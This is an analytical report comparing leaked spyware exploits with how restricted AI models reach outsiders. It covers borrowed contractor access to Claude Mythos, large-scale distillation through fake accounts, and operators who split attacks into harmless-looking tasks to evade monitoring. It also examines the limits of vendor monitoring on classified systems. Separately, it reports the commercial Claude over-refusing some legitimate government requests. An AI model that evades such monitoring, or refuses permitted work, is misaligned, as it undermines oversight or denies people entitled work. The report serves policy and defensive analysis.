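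| NSA tools seen in 2016 | Probably capture in use | Chinese espionage group | Unknown | Espionage |
| Exploits matching those of Intellexa and NSO | Unknown; perhaps resale | APT29 | About two months | Attacks on visitors to Mongolian government websites |
| Trenchant's exploits | Insider, then resale | Operation Zero and at least one other buyer | Unknown | Millions of dollars in lost business; no victims named |
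| Coruna | Unknown; probably resale | Suspected Russian group, then criminals | Months | At least 42,000 devices |
| DarkSword | Unknown; perhaps a shared supplier | Several vendors and state groups | Weeks | Targets in four countries |

Vetting customers would not have stopped Williams, since he was not a customer. Staff checks mattered here, and a defence contractor already has stricter ones than most spyware firms. A simpler precaution would have been to keep Williams, as head of the business, away from an inquiry in which he was a possible suspect.

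Vetting buyers also does not keep intruders out of a vendor's network. It might have indirectly reduced the risk at Hacking Team, whose intruder said he acted because the company helped governments spy on journalists and activists. A vendor with fewer abusive customers gives such people less of a motive. But vetting does not protect against foreign spies or thieves, who will want the code whoever the customers are.

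Vetting is best suited to preventing resale. A careful vendor can refuse buyers with a history of passing tools on, forbid transfers by contract, and stop supporting customers who break that rule. These measures only help if the tool reaches others through a customer. That may have happened with Coruna, whose first known user was a vendor's customer. It is also one of several possible explanations for how APT29 got the exploits it used.

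A target can also obtain a copy of a hacking tool when it is used against them. Vetting buyers does not prevent this, though having fewer customers and operations gives targets fewer chances. Such captures also help defenders. For instance, the Citizen Lab captured Pegasus through a link sent to Ahmed Mansoor, which allowed Apple to fix the flaws the spyware exploited.

Vetting customers would have made little or no difference in the cases where the route is reasonably clear, though it might have helped in some of the others. A government-only rule does some good by keeping criminals from buying directly from the vendor, but none of the criminals in these cases needed to buy that way.

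The Williams case led some activists to question private firms' role in developing exploits. Uren thinks governments need those firms. He argues that the FBI and the NSA want different things from an exploit, that the NSA won't share its best ones with agencies that might waste them, and that many smaller agencies could never build their own. He expects governments to demand better personnel security from contractors rather than stop using them. He also thinks secrets are arguably less likely to leak from an intelligence agency than from a company, though he grants that no security is perfect. The record supports that last claim less than one might expect, since the costliest leak in the table came from an intelligence agency and one more like it would outweigh many thefts from vendors.

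### Leaks nobody has found

The known leaks are probably not typical. Google recovered all of Coruna only after criminals had put it on a very large number of websites. An intelligence service that bought the same kit and used it on ten people might never have been noticed. The known cases may therefore overstate how often government tools reach criminals and understate how often they reach other governments. There is also no count of the tools that agencies and vendors have kept safe, so the share that leaks is unknown.

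A leaked exploit loses value with time because software makers fix flaws. A buyer who wants to get into the phone of one careful diplomat needs an exploit that works on the latest update, but a criminal who will rob anybody can use an older one. Google recovered one Coruna flaw in February 2025, more than a year after Apple had fixed it, and the mass attacks came after that. As an exploit ages, its buyers probably shift from spies to criminals, which is roughly the order in which Google saw Coruna's users.

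The owner of a stolen exploit can make it lose value sooner by telling the software's maker about the flaw, as the NSA reportedly did with Microsoft. But the owner then loses the tool too, and so has a strong incentive to wait. Trenchant knew by October 2024 that a foreign broker had some of its code, and it is not publicly known whether anyone warned the companies whose products were exposed. The owner of a stolen AI model would not have this option, because no software update would disable the copy.

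## How restricted AI capabilities reach people outside the list

Copying an exploit gives someone all of it, but a hosted model is harder to take because customers receive only its answers while the weights stay on the provider's computers. Outsiders can still use a customer's access, steal the weights, train a rival model on the answers, or wait until somebody else builds an equivalent. Using a customer's access, training on answers and waiting have all worked to some degree in 2026, but there is little public evidence about theft of weights.

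### Borrowed access to Mythos

On 21 April 2026, two weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Bloomberg reported that a few people outside Project Glasswing had been using the model since the day of the announcement. They belonged to a private online group that collects information about unreleased AI models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models and helped the group get access. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, so the access was almost certainly real.

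The account of what the group did with Mythos is less certain because it comes from one anonymous source. The source said members used the model regularly but avoided hacking tasks, reportedly so they would not be detected. The source also claimed the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group described its motive as curiosity.

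Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no sign that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. The wording suggests that the company learned of the access from reporters. If so, it had failed to spot the group in its logs for two weeks, perhaps because harmless requests from a contractor's account look much like a contractor's normal work.

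Anthropic expanded the Glasswing programme six weeks after Bloomberg reported the incident. Its security requirements for the new members would help against this kind of leak, whether or not the incident prompted them.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that David Lindner, the security chief of the software firm Contrast Security, thought a leak "was bound to happen". He estimated that thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access. Even with only 50 organisations on the list, every employee and supplier with a login could leak access. Lindner also concluded that China must already have got in. That doesn't follow from the evidence, although a foreign intelligence service could recruit a contractor too.

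One known case is a poor guide to how often this happens. These users showed a journalist what they had done, but a spy would have kept quiet. A provider can make it harder to borrow access by giving each contractor a personal login that expires, limiting the number of outside systems that connect to the model, and checking whether requests fit the job. It can also close the account once it finds an intruder. The owners of the exploits in the Coruna kit had no similar way to cut off people who obtained them.

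### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights no longer needs an account to use it. Customer vetting, identity checks, monitoring and bans all depend on requests passing through the provider, so none of them work on a stolen copy. The thief could also publish the copy for anyone to use.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the same loss of control over published weights in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The main difference with a stolen model is that the thief may keep it secret, leaving defenders unaware that they need to prepare.

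The files are large, but they can fit on a portable drive. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), which comes to 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. Sending that much data over a network takes time, so a developer can slow a theft by capping outgoing traffic and detect one by setting an alarm for sudden increases. Running a model this large takes a lot of expensive hardware, which would hinder an ordinary criminal more than a state.

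Developers and outside evaluators have not promised that such measures would stop a state. The security standard that Anthropic adopted for its strongest models in May 2025 was meant to protect against criminal gangs and corporate spies, but not against state programmes that specifically target the company. A year earlier, the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, had concluded in *Securing AI Model Weights* that protection against the most capable attackers would need significantly more investment over several years. Both judgements predate the models of 2026, which are more valuable to steal but may also help their developers find weaknesses in their own networks.

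Distributing a model more widely gives attackers more places to target. Glasswing members could reach Mythos Preview through three cloud companies, which presumably either held the weights or gave Anthropic secure storage for them. Installing a model on a government's classified network creates another copy, usually better protected but exposed to that network's own insiders. Peter Williams took exploits from a network with no internet connection, so isolation alone would not protect a model either.

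Nobody has shown that the Mythos group or the copying campaigns described below obtained any model weights. That is weak evidence that the weights are secure, because a state that had stolen a model would gain most by using it secretly.

### Training a rival on the answers

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can do the same with someone else's model, without access to its weights, by sending it huge numbers of questions and training on the answers. The resulting model won't be an exact copy, but it may learn to do many of the same tasks.

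In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. The exchanges were mainly about coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts to the companies with high confidence, partly through technical details that matched particular staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot.

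A larger case followed within months. In a letter to US senators dated 10 June, Anthropic accused people linked to Alibaba of using roughly 25,000 fake accounts to run 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June (ChinaTechNews, *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic*, 2026). That averages about 640,000 exchanges a day.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt, starting in early July, to extract the private reasoning that the company's models produce before they answer. That reasoning is useful to a competitor because it contains the intermediate steps as well as the result. OpenAI said the operators had not broken its encryption or accessed stored conversations.

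In September a joint US advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), went further than the companies had. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, called distillation the core of their development strategy, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. It also said Moonshot had used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

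#### What the accused companies and others reply

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to Anthropic's February accusations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. China's commerce ministry responded to the American announcements on 9 September. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that a ministry spokesperson called the charges groundless, described distillation as common practice and said some US firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry defended distillation more than it denied the specific campaigns.

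Moonshot has argued in reply that Kimi K3 improved mainly because of its own new architecture. 佘 (2026) repeats this argument with approval in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng, and adds that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, improved again after American companies had strengthened their defences. That is some evidence that Chinese developers can do more than copy. But K3.1 Pro builds on K3, so anything K3 learned from other models may have carried over, and outsiders don't know how well the new defences worked.

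Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that several independent researchers also pointed to a lack of evidence for the claim about Kimi K3. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence linking part of its case to Moonshot.

The dates support some of this scepticism. The public could use Fable 5 for three days in June and then from 1 July, and people were already arguing about Kimi K3 by 23 July. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers late in training, but hardly for most of the work on a model that size. The advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek copied by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were not released until later in 2025, so that part of the list is wrong or badly worded. These problems don't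 disprove the traffic that Anthropic recorded, but they do mean that the number of exchanges is better established than the amount of ability they transferred.

#### Whether a customer list prevents it

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the copying campaigns show how an exclusion by nationality works when everyone else can sign up. Resellers ran large networks of false accounts, one with more than 20,000 at a time, and mixed copying requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

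Gaining access this way is much harder when a model is limited to a short list of named organisations. The models that the agencies accuse DeepSeek and Moonshot of copying were all open to public use. Someone with a false account could not easily pose as an approved customer such as Cisco, and a real partner that sent millions of repetitive questions would stand out. Customer lists therefore probably slow distillation of the models they cover.

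Access restrictions do less to contain a model's capabilities when the developer sells a closely related model to everyone. A rival could learn a good deal of general coding skill from Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, and that skill also helps with finding flaws in software.

Anthropic has responded by using tools that look for coordinated accounts, tightening identity checks and sharing warning signs with other developers. The three US agencies also suggest subtly altering answers to suspected copiers so that they learn less. This could work, but an honest customer suspected by mistake, such as a hospital checking its own code, would get worse answers without being told.

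### Open models that catch up

Outsiders can also wait for an open-weight model to match the restricted model's capabilities. Using it breaks no rule and avoids most safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI.

How long outsiders must wait depends on the skill. In July, AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts per task for each model. It did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released just under seven months before it. The network had no human defenders or active security software, so the test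 compares models but does not predict whether real attacks would succeed. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing institute, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking skills of any open-weight model at its release, but was still significantly less capable than the best closed American models.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, narrowed part of that gap, according to the company's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests finding known flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests exploiting flaws, it scored 54.4% against 78.0%. In a six-hour test of attack development, it completed 130 tasks, compared with 247 for Mythos 5. Open models thus seem to have caught up first in finding flaws,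 the skill defenders need most, while the restricted models kept more of their lead in attack.

Z.ai also restricted GLM-5.3 at first. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that only selected security partners could use it, in controlled environments. By October, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ranked it as the leading open-weight model for cybersecurity.

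#### Why one estimate is three months and another is six

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that, as of 16 October, open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. Epoch used the cybersecurity version of its Capabilities Index, which combines results from different tests into one score, to find when the best closed models were at GLM-5.3's level.

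Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used a different index, the firm Artificial Analysis's measure of general AI ability. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, so the gap was about three months. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

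| Skill | Open-weight model | Lag | Date of estimate in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | July |
| Attacks on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | July |
| Hacking, combined score | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | October |
| General ability | Best open models, on average | 4 months | May |
| General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | December |

Much of the difference comes from what the tests cover. On Epoch's general measure, published in May, open models were only four months behind. They therefore appear to be further behind in hacking than in general ability, even when the same organisation measures both.

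The two estimates also concern different models. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, after Epoch's estimate. It first deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits, as Maier describes, so K3.1 Pro may have closed the gap in general capability but not the one in hacking. Others could try to train that ability back in, which they could not do with a closed model.

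Raschka's figure also depends on the date, since it grows daily until a better open model appears. It was 64 days when K3.1 Pro's weights came out. He compares open models only with closed ones that the public can use, and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A partner who got a restricted model before its public release had a longer lead than his figure implies.

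The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trail by four to six months on tests with public questions but by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may tune their models to public tests, or the questions may end up in the training data. Estimates that rely on public tests therefore probably understate the lag somewhat.

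American customer lists cannot slow the spread of capabilities through open models from Z.ai and Moonshot, because the lists do not bind those companies. The White House framework also reportedly exempts open models. Developers can delay publishing the weights or remove dangerous skills first, as these two companies partly did. Anthropic argues that limits on exports of advanced chips also help, because both training and large-scale copying need them, though it competes with the companies those limits would hold back.

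### Exploits and fixes outlast access

People outside the list can obtain a restricted model's output without ever using the model. If an admitted user asks it for an exploit, the code still works after the provider closes the account. An employee can sell the exploit, as Williams sold Trenchant's, and a broker can resell it without knowing that an AI model wrote it. The Next Web reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in testing, so a dishonest partner could quickly collect a large stock.

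If the provider kept a record of the dishonest partner's requests, it can see which flaws the model found and warn the software's makers. This gives it an advantage over an exploit maker that has lost its code. The provider cannot do this if the contract forbids such records or the model runs on a classified network.

Legitimate use of a restricted model can also help outsiders find flaws. Mozilla said it had used Mythos Preview to find and patch 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and anyone can read the changed code in open-source software. Epoch reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but Mozilla had not yet sent them to users as an update. Software makers can reduce the danger by publishing the code and the update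 together, though people who are slow to install it remain exposed.

### How long a restriction can last

A software update can make an exploit useless by fixing the flaw it targets, but a copied model can still be used to find others. The model will gradually become less useful as defenders with newer models repair the flaws it can find, but that takes far longer than one update. A provider can withdraw hosted access to a model within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June, but nobody can withdraw an exploit that is already on a thief's computer.

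A developer planning a limited release therefore has to decide whom it is trying to delay. The Mythos restriction failed on the first day against a small group with a friend at a supplier. A state might steal the weights at any time, and the developer might not know. Restricting access delays everyone else until a public or open-weight model offers much the same ability.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so an open equivalent would arrive in October or early November if Epoch's lag of six to seven months held. This is a rough guide at best, as AISI warned that the earlier gap could not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking skill it saw in April. In August, GLM-5.3 was still well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws. The wait was shorter for general ability. K3.1 Pro overtook Fable 5 on Raschka's index 148 days after Fable's first release, although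 K3.1 Pro's exploit-writing had been cut back.

It is therefore reasonable to plan on a restriction on advanced hacking skills working for about six months, give or take several months. In that time, defenders have to find the flaws, write the fixes and get people to install them. Closed competitors may end the exclusivity sooner, as GPT-5.6 Sol did three months after the Mythos announcement, although their safeguards still withhold some of the most dangerous help. A developer can gain a new lead by restricting a stronger model, but keeping the old one restricted after an open equivalent exists would mainly inconvenience people who obey the rules.

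## Whether a vendor can detect and stop abuse by a government customer

A vendor checks a government agency before the sale and perhaps once a year afterward, but the agency can start abusing the product at any time. To prevent that harm, the vendor has to notice the abuse, have a contract that forbids it, and be able to make the customer stop. Spyware vendors can usually cut off a customer's access, but they have rarely been the first to notice abuse.

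### What NSO can see and what it can switch off

Evidence from WhatsApp's lawsuit over the 2019 attack on about 1,400 of its users complicates NSO Group's claim that it neither operates Pegasus nor knows whom its customers target (*Transparency and Responsibility Report 2021*). The Record's *Testimony from NSO Group raises questions about its culpability for spyware abuses* describes sworn depositions in which NSO executives explained how the attack worked. WhatsApp's lawyers concluded that the customers' role was "minimal", because a customer only entered a phone number and pressed "Install". NSO had obtained the WhatsApp accounts used in the attack, and it controlled the servers that installed Pegasus and passed the stolen data to the customer.

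NSO's opponent called the customers' role "minimal", but that understates it, because customers chose the targets, and that choice largely decides whether an operation is police work or abuse. NSO still denied that its staff can see the intelligence collected. The depositions don't disprove that, since a company can run a delivery system without reading what passes through it, though Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at the digital rights group Access Now, thought NSO may have had access. The depositions do indicate that these attacks depended on servers NSO controlled, so it could have stopped any of the customers if it had known about the abuse.

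NSO first sought to end WhatsApp's lawsuit by claiming the immunity that American law gives foreign governments, but an appeals court rejected that argument in 2021. In December 2024 the trial judge, Phyllis Hamilton, found NSO liable for breaking computer fraud laws and WhatsApp's terms of service. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $445,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages. That October the judge cut the punitive damages to about $4 million but permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp, and NSO appealed. The ban probably matters more than the money, because NSO had charged up to $6.8 million for a one-year licence to its WhatsApp attack methods.

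By its own account, NSO disconnected five customers between 2016 and mid-2021 after investigating misuse, and gave up more than $100 million in revenue. It reported suspending or terminating another six in 2022 and 2023, at a cost of $57 million. For 2024 it reported three investigations and one termination. NSO doesn't name the customers, so outsiders cannot check who first reported the abuse or how long it had lasted. NSO puts misuse at under 0.5% of uses, but cutting off 12 customers is a lot for a company that has served around 60 at a time, and makes misuse look less exceptional.

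NSO Group generally begins an investigation when someone accuses a customer of abuse. It can then ask to see how the customer used the system, and the contract requires the customer to agree. This works only if a target finds the spyware and someone connects it to a particular agency. The hacking of Princess Haya was a partial exception, because an adviser to NSO warned her lawyers on the same day as an outside researcher did. So NSO evidently has some way of learning about misuse before newspapers report it.

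A vendor may also restore a customer's access after cutting it off. The New York Times Magazine reported in 2022 that NSO cut off Saudi Arabia after Jamal Khashoggi's murder and restored its access the following year, with encouragement from the Israeli government. According to the magazine, Israel's defence ministry later let the Saudi licence lapse, then renewed it after the Saudi crown prince telephoned Israel's prime minister. A vendor's decision to drop a customer may therefore last only as long as the licensing state agrees with it.

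### Three cut-offs in 2025

Paragon, Cellebrite and Microsoft each cut off a government customer in 2025, and enough is public about these cases to compare them.

On 31 January, WhatsApp notified about 90 users that someone had targeted them with Graphite, Paragon's spyware. They included Francesco Cancellato, the editor of the Italian news site Fanpage, and activists who rescue migrants at sea. Within a week, newspapers reported that Paragon had ended its contracts with Italy. A parliamentary committee later established that Italy's domestic intelligence service had used Graphite since 2023 and its foreign service since January 2024. Graphite kept a log that the agencies could not erase, but the log was on a server that Paragon could not access.

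Paragon said it had offered to help find out whether anyone had used Graphite on Cancellato, and that it ended the contracts when the authorities declined. The Italian government said the two sides had agreed to stop, and officials objected that a check by the company would expose secret information. Paragon could end the contracts, but it couldn't find out whether Graphite had been used on him. The committee found no evidence that either service had targeted him.

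Cellebrite, another Israeli firm, sells police forces tools that unlock phones and copy their contents. Amnesty reported in December 2024 that Serbian authorities had used the tools on journalists and activists and then put spyware on some of their phones. Nine days after the report, the authorities used a Cellebrite product on a student protester's phone. Cellebrite announced in late February 2025 that it had stopped the Serbian customers concerned from using its products. The Citizen Lab reported similar uses in Jordan and Kenya in early 2026, but Cellebrite did not announce a similar cut-off at the time.

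In August 2025, The Guardian and two Israeli-Palestinian news outlets reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic spying agency, had been storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud since 2022. Three months earlier, Microsoft had announced that a review had found no evidence that the military had used its products to harm people in Gaza. After the news reports, Microsoft ordered a second review, and on 25 September it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. The unit had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the Guardian article.

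| Vendor and customer | Who raised the alarm | How long it had run | What the customer lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragon and Italy | WhatsApp | A year or more of use; the length of any abuse is disputed | Graphite |
| Cellebrite and Serbia | Amnesty | At least a year | The products, for the agencies concerned |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Journalists | About three years | Some storage and AI services, after it had reportedly moved the data |

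Outsiders reported the abuse in every case. These cases may be unusual, since a vendor that finds abuse itself can drop the customer without telling anyone, and NSO may have dropped some of its unnamed customers that way. But publicity clearly made a difference at Microsoft, whose earlier review had found nothing.

Microsoft's experience is the most relevant to AI because the recordings were stored on its own computers. Microsoft promises customers not to look at their data, so it did not examine the recordings even during its second review, which relied on business records such as accounts and staff emails. Most government customers would insist on the same promise. A host may therefore be technically able to see what a customer is doing but learn of it only after others do.

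### What a hosted AI provider can see

Providers of hosted AI models usually monitor use more closely than storage companies do, because their software screens requests as they arrive. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had caught a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The operators had posed as security testers and split the work into harmless-looking tasks. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and closed accounts as it identified them over the next ten days. Some of the attacks had already succeeded, but Anthropic discovered the abuse itself, unlike the three vendors above.

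Misuse by an approved agency is harder to detect than misuse by an intruder. A police analyst may have good reason to ask a model to summarise a suspect's messages or list everyone the suspect called. The provider could see the request and the name, but not whether a judge had signed a warrant or whether the "suspect" was a reporter whose source was inconvenient to the government. It could require a case number with each request but couldn't verify it. Monitoring is better at detecting dangerous types of work, such as writing an exploit, than at detecting ordinary work done for an improper reason, which describes most political surveillance.

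Filters can also block a government's legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic then worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem.

### What remains on a classified system

A vendor loses much of this control when its model runs on a government's classified systems. The fullest public description of this is in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon. The ruling covers Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security agencies.

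| Control | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Shapes what the model will do | Also shapes what it will do, with fewer refusals of government work |
| Automatic monitoring | Detects harmful activity and can sometimes step in | Scores requests for risk but cannot step in; Anthropic cannot see the scores |
| Usage policy | Bans listed uses | Has fewer bans, which Anthropic cannot enforce technically |
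| Cut-off | Anthropic can close an account | Anthropic cannot shut down or change a model already installed |

Anthropic can't read the requests the Pentagon sends to its models. It can offer a newer model, but the Pentagon and the cloud companies test each one before anyone uses it. Anthropic therefore has less power over the Pentagon than NSO has over the buyers of Pegasus, because NSO can switch off their systems. If an agency broke Anthropic's usage policy, Anthropic would have to hear about it from the agency, a contractor or a journalist.

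Training is the only technical control that stays with the model wherever it runs. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports a court's observation that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A trained refusal works even if nobody is monitoring the model's use. But neither the model nor its vendor can inspect a warrant, so the model will refuse some lawful requests and accept some improper ones.

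### Anthropic's two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and even offensive hacking, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon seemed content with these terms. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

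That autumn the Pentagon asked for a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing law. For example, American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a model could assemble them into a profile of almost anyone. He also argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

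The Pentagon replied that officials, not a supplier, must decide among lawful military uses. Its spokesman said the department did not want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or build weapons that operate without human involvement. The dispute was therefore largely about who could rule out these uses. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic had suggested that the Pentagon call the company in real time to ask for exceptions. He also said an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, and that these questions made him doubt whether the software would keep working when troops needed it. Press reports identified the operation as the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the raid.

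On 24 February, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Amodei three days to accept the new term. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the label would imply that Claude is a danger to the military, while invoking the Act would imply that it is essential. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the label and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company.

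Congress created the label to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. The Pentagon chose a penalty that went well beyond ending a contract. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about it, and the company estimated the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

### Two courts, two results

The Pentagon sent Anthropic two letters on 4 March, each based on a different law, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, which is why it has both won and lost.

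Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand and applied a law about sabotage by adversaries too broadly. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model during an operation, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody fully understands. Lin also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March to say they were "very close" to a deal. Two days earlier, he had described the company as an unacceptable threat.

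On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one, upholding the label under a broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the reasoning. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive, because the legal test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". It accepted that Anthropic might have no remote switch, but pointed out that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon cannot use old versions forever. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces a passage in which the majority also rejected the free speech claim, reasoning that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without trouble and that the Pentagon acted only after the company refused the contract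 term.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deceptive sabotage but not a contractor that openly enforces limits on its product. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's terms and being officially labeled a security threat.

The Washington ruling is more damaging to the idea of use limits, though Judge Lin's findings about motive are more dramatic. If the ruling stands, a restriction that a company declares in advance and trains into its model can count as the security risk. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic, criticised the decision for adding to contractors' uncertainty.

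On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, but Judge Lin's ruling bars the government from enforcing the wider boycott. Despite the government's legal position, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was testing Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April.

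### The terms other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, and said the contract ruled out domestic mass surveillance and that the Pentagon would not use its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. OpenAI planned to run the models in the cloud with its own safety filters and to involve staff with security clearances. Press reports said xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had already accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work, and Google reportedly agreed to similar terms in April.

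Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff, but he was writing about a rival that had just taken Anthropic's customer. If OpenAI really does run its own filters and has cleared staff on a classified system, it may see more there than Anthropic ever could. Still, OpenAI's limit on weapons largely follows existing law and Pentagon policy, which the government can change, and the public cannot check how the filters work.

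### Can limits on use replace limits on customers?

A vendor that could reliably enforce limits on use would have much less need to sort customers by category. It could sell to a police force and a hospital on the same terms and cut off whichever broke them. That may work for ordinary hosted access. On a classified system, the vendor cannot see or stop a breach of its terms, so its decision whether to supply the agency matters much more.

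Enforcement also depends on the customer's power over the vendor. Paragon, Cellebrite and Microsoft each cut off a foreign government that could do little to them except take its business elsewhere. Anthropic was dealing with its own government, which has much more power over it. The NSA is a prospective user of the strongest models and also decides which of them the official testing scheme covers. The Commerce Department can stop exports of a model overnight, as it did in June, and the White House reportedly approves the partner lists. No public evidence connects the June directive to the Pentagon dispute, but a company that needs these permissions from the government has good reason not to accuse it of breaking a contract.

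Anthropic's refusal to delete its rules was enough to cause this, without the Pentagon having to break them. In the spyware cases, by contrast, customers lost the product after someone exposed their conduct.

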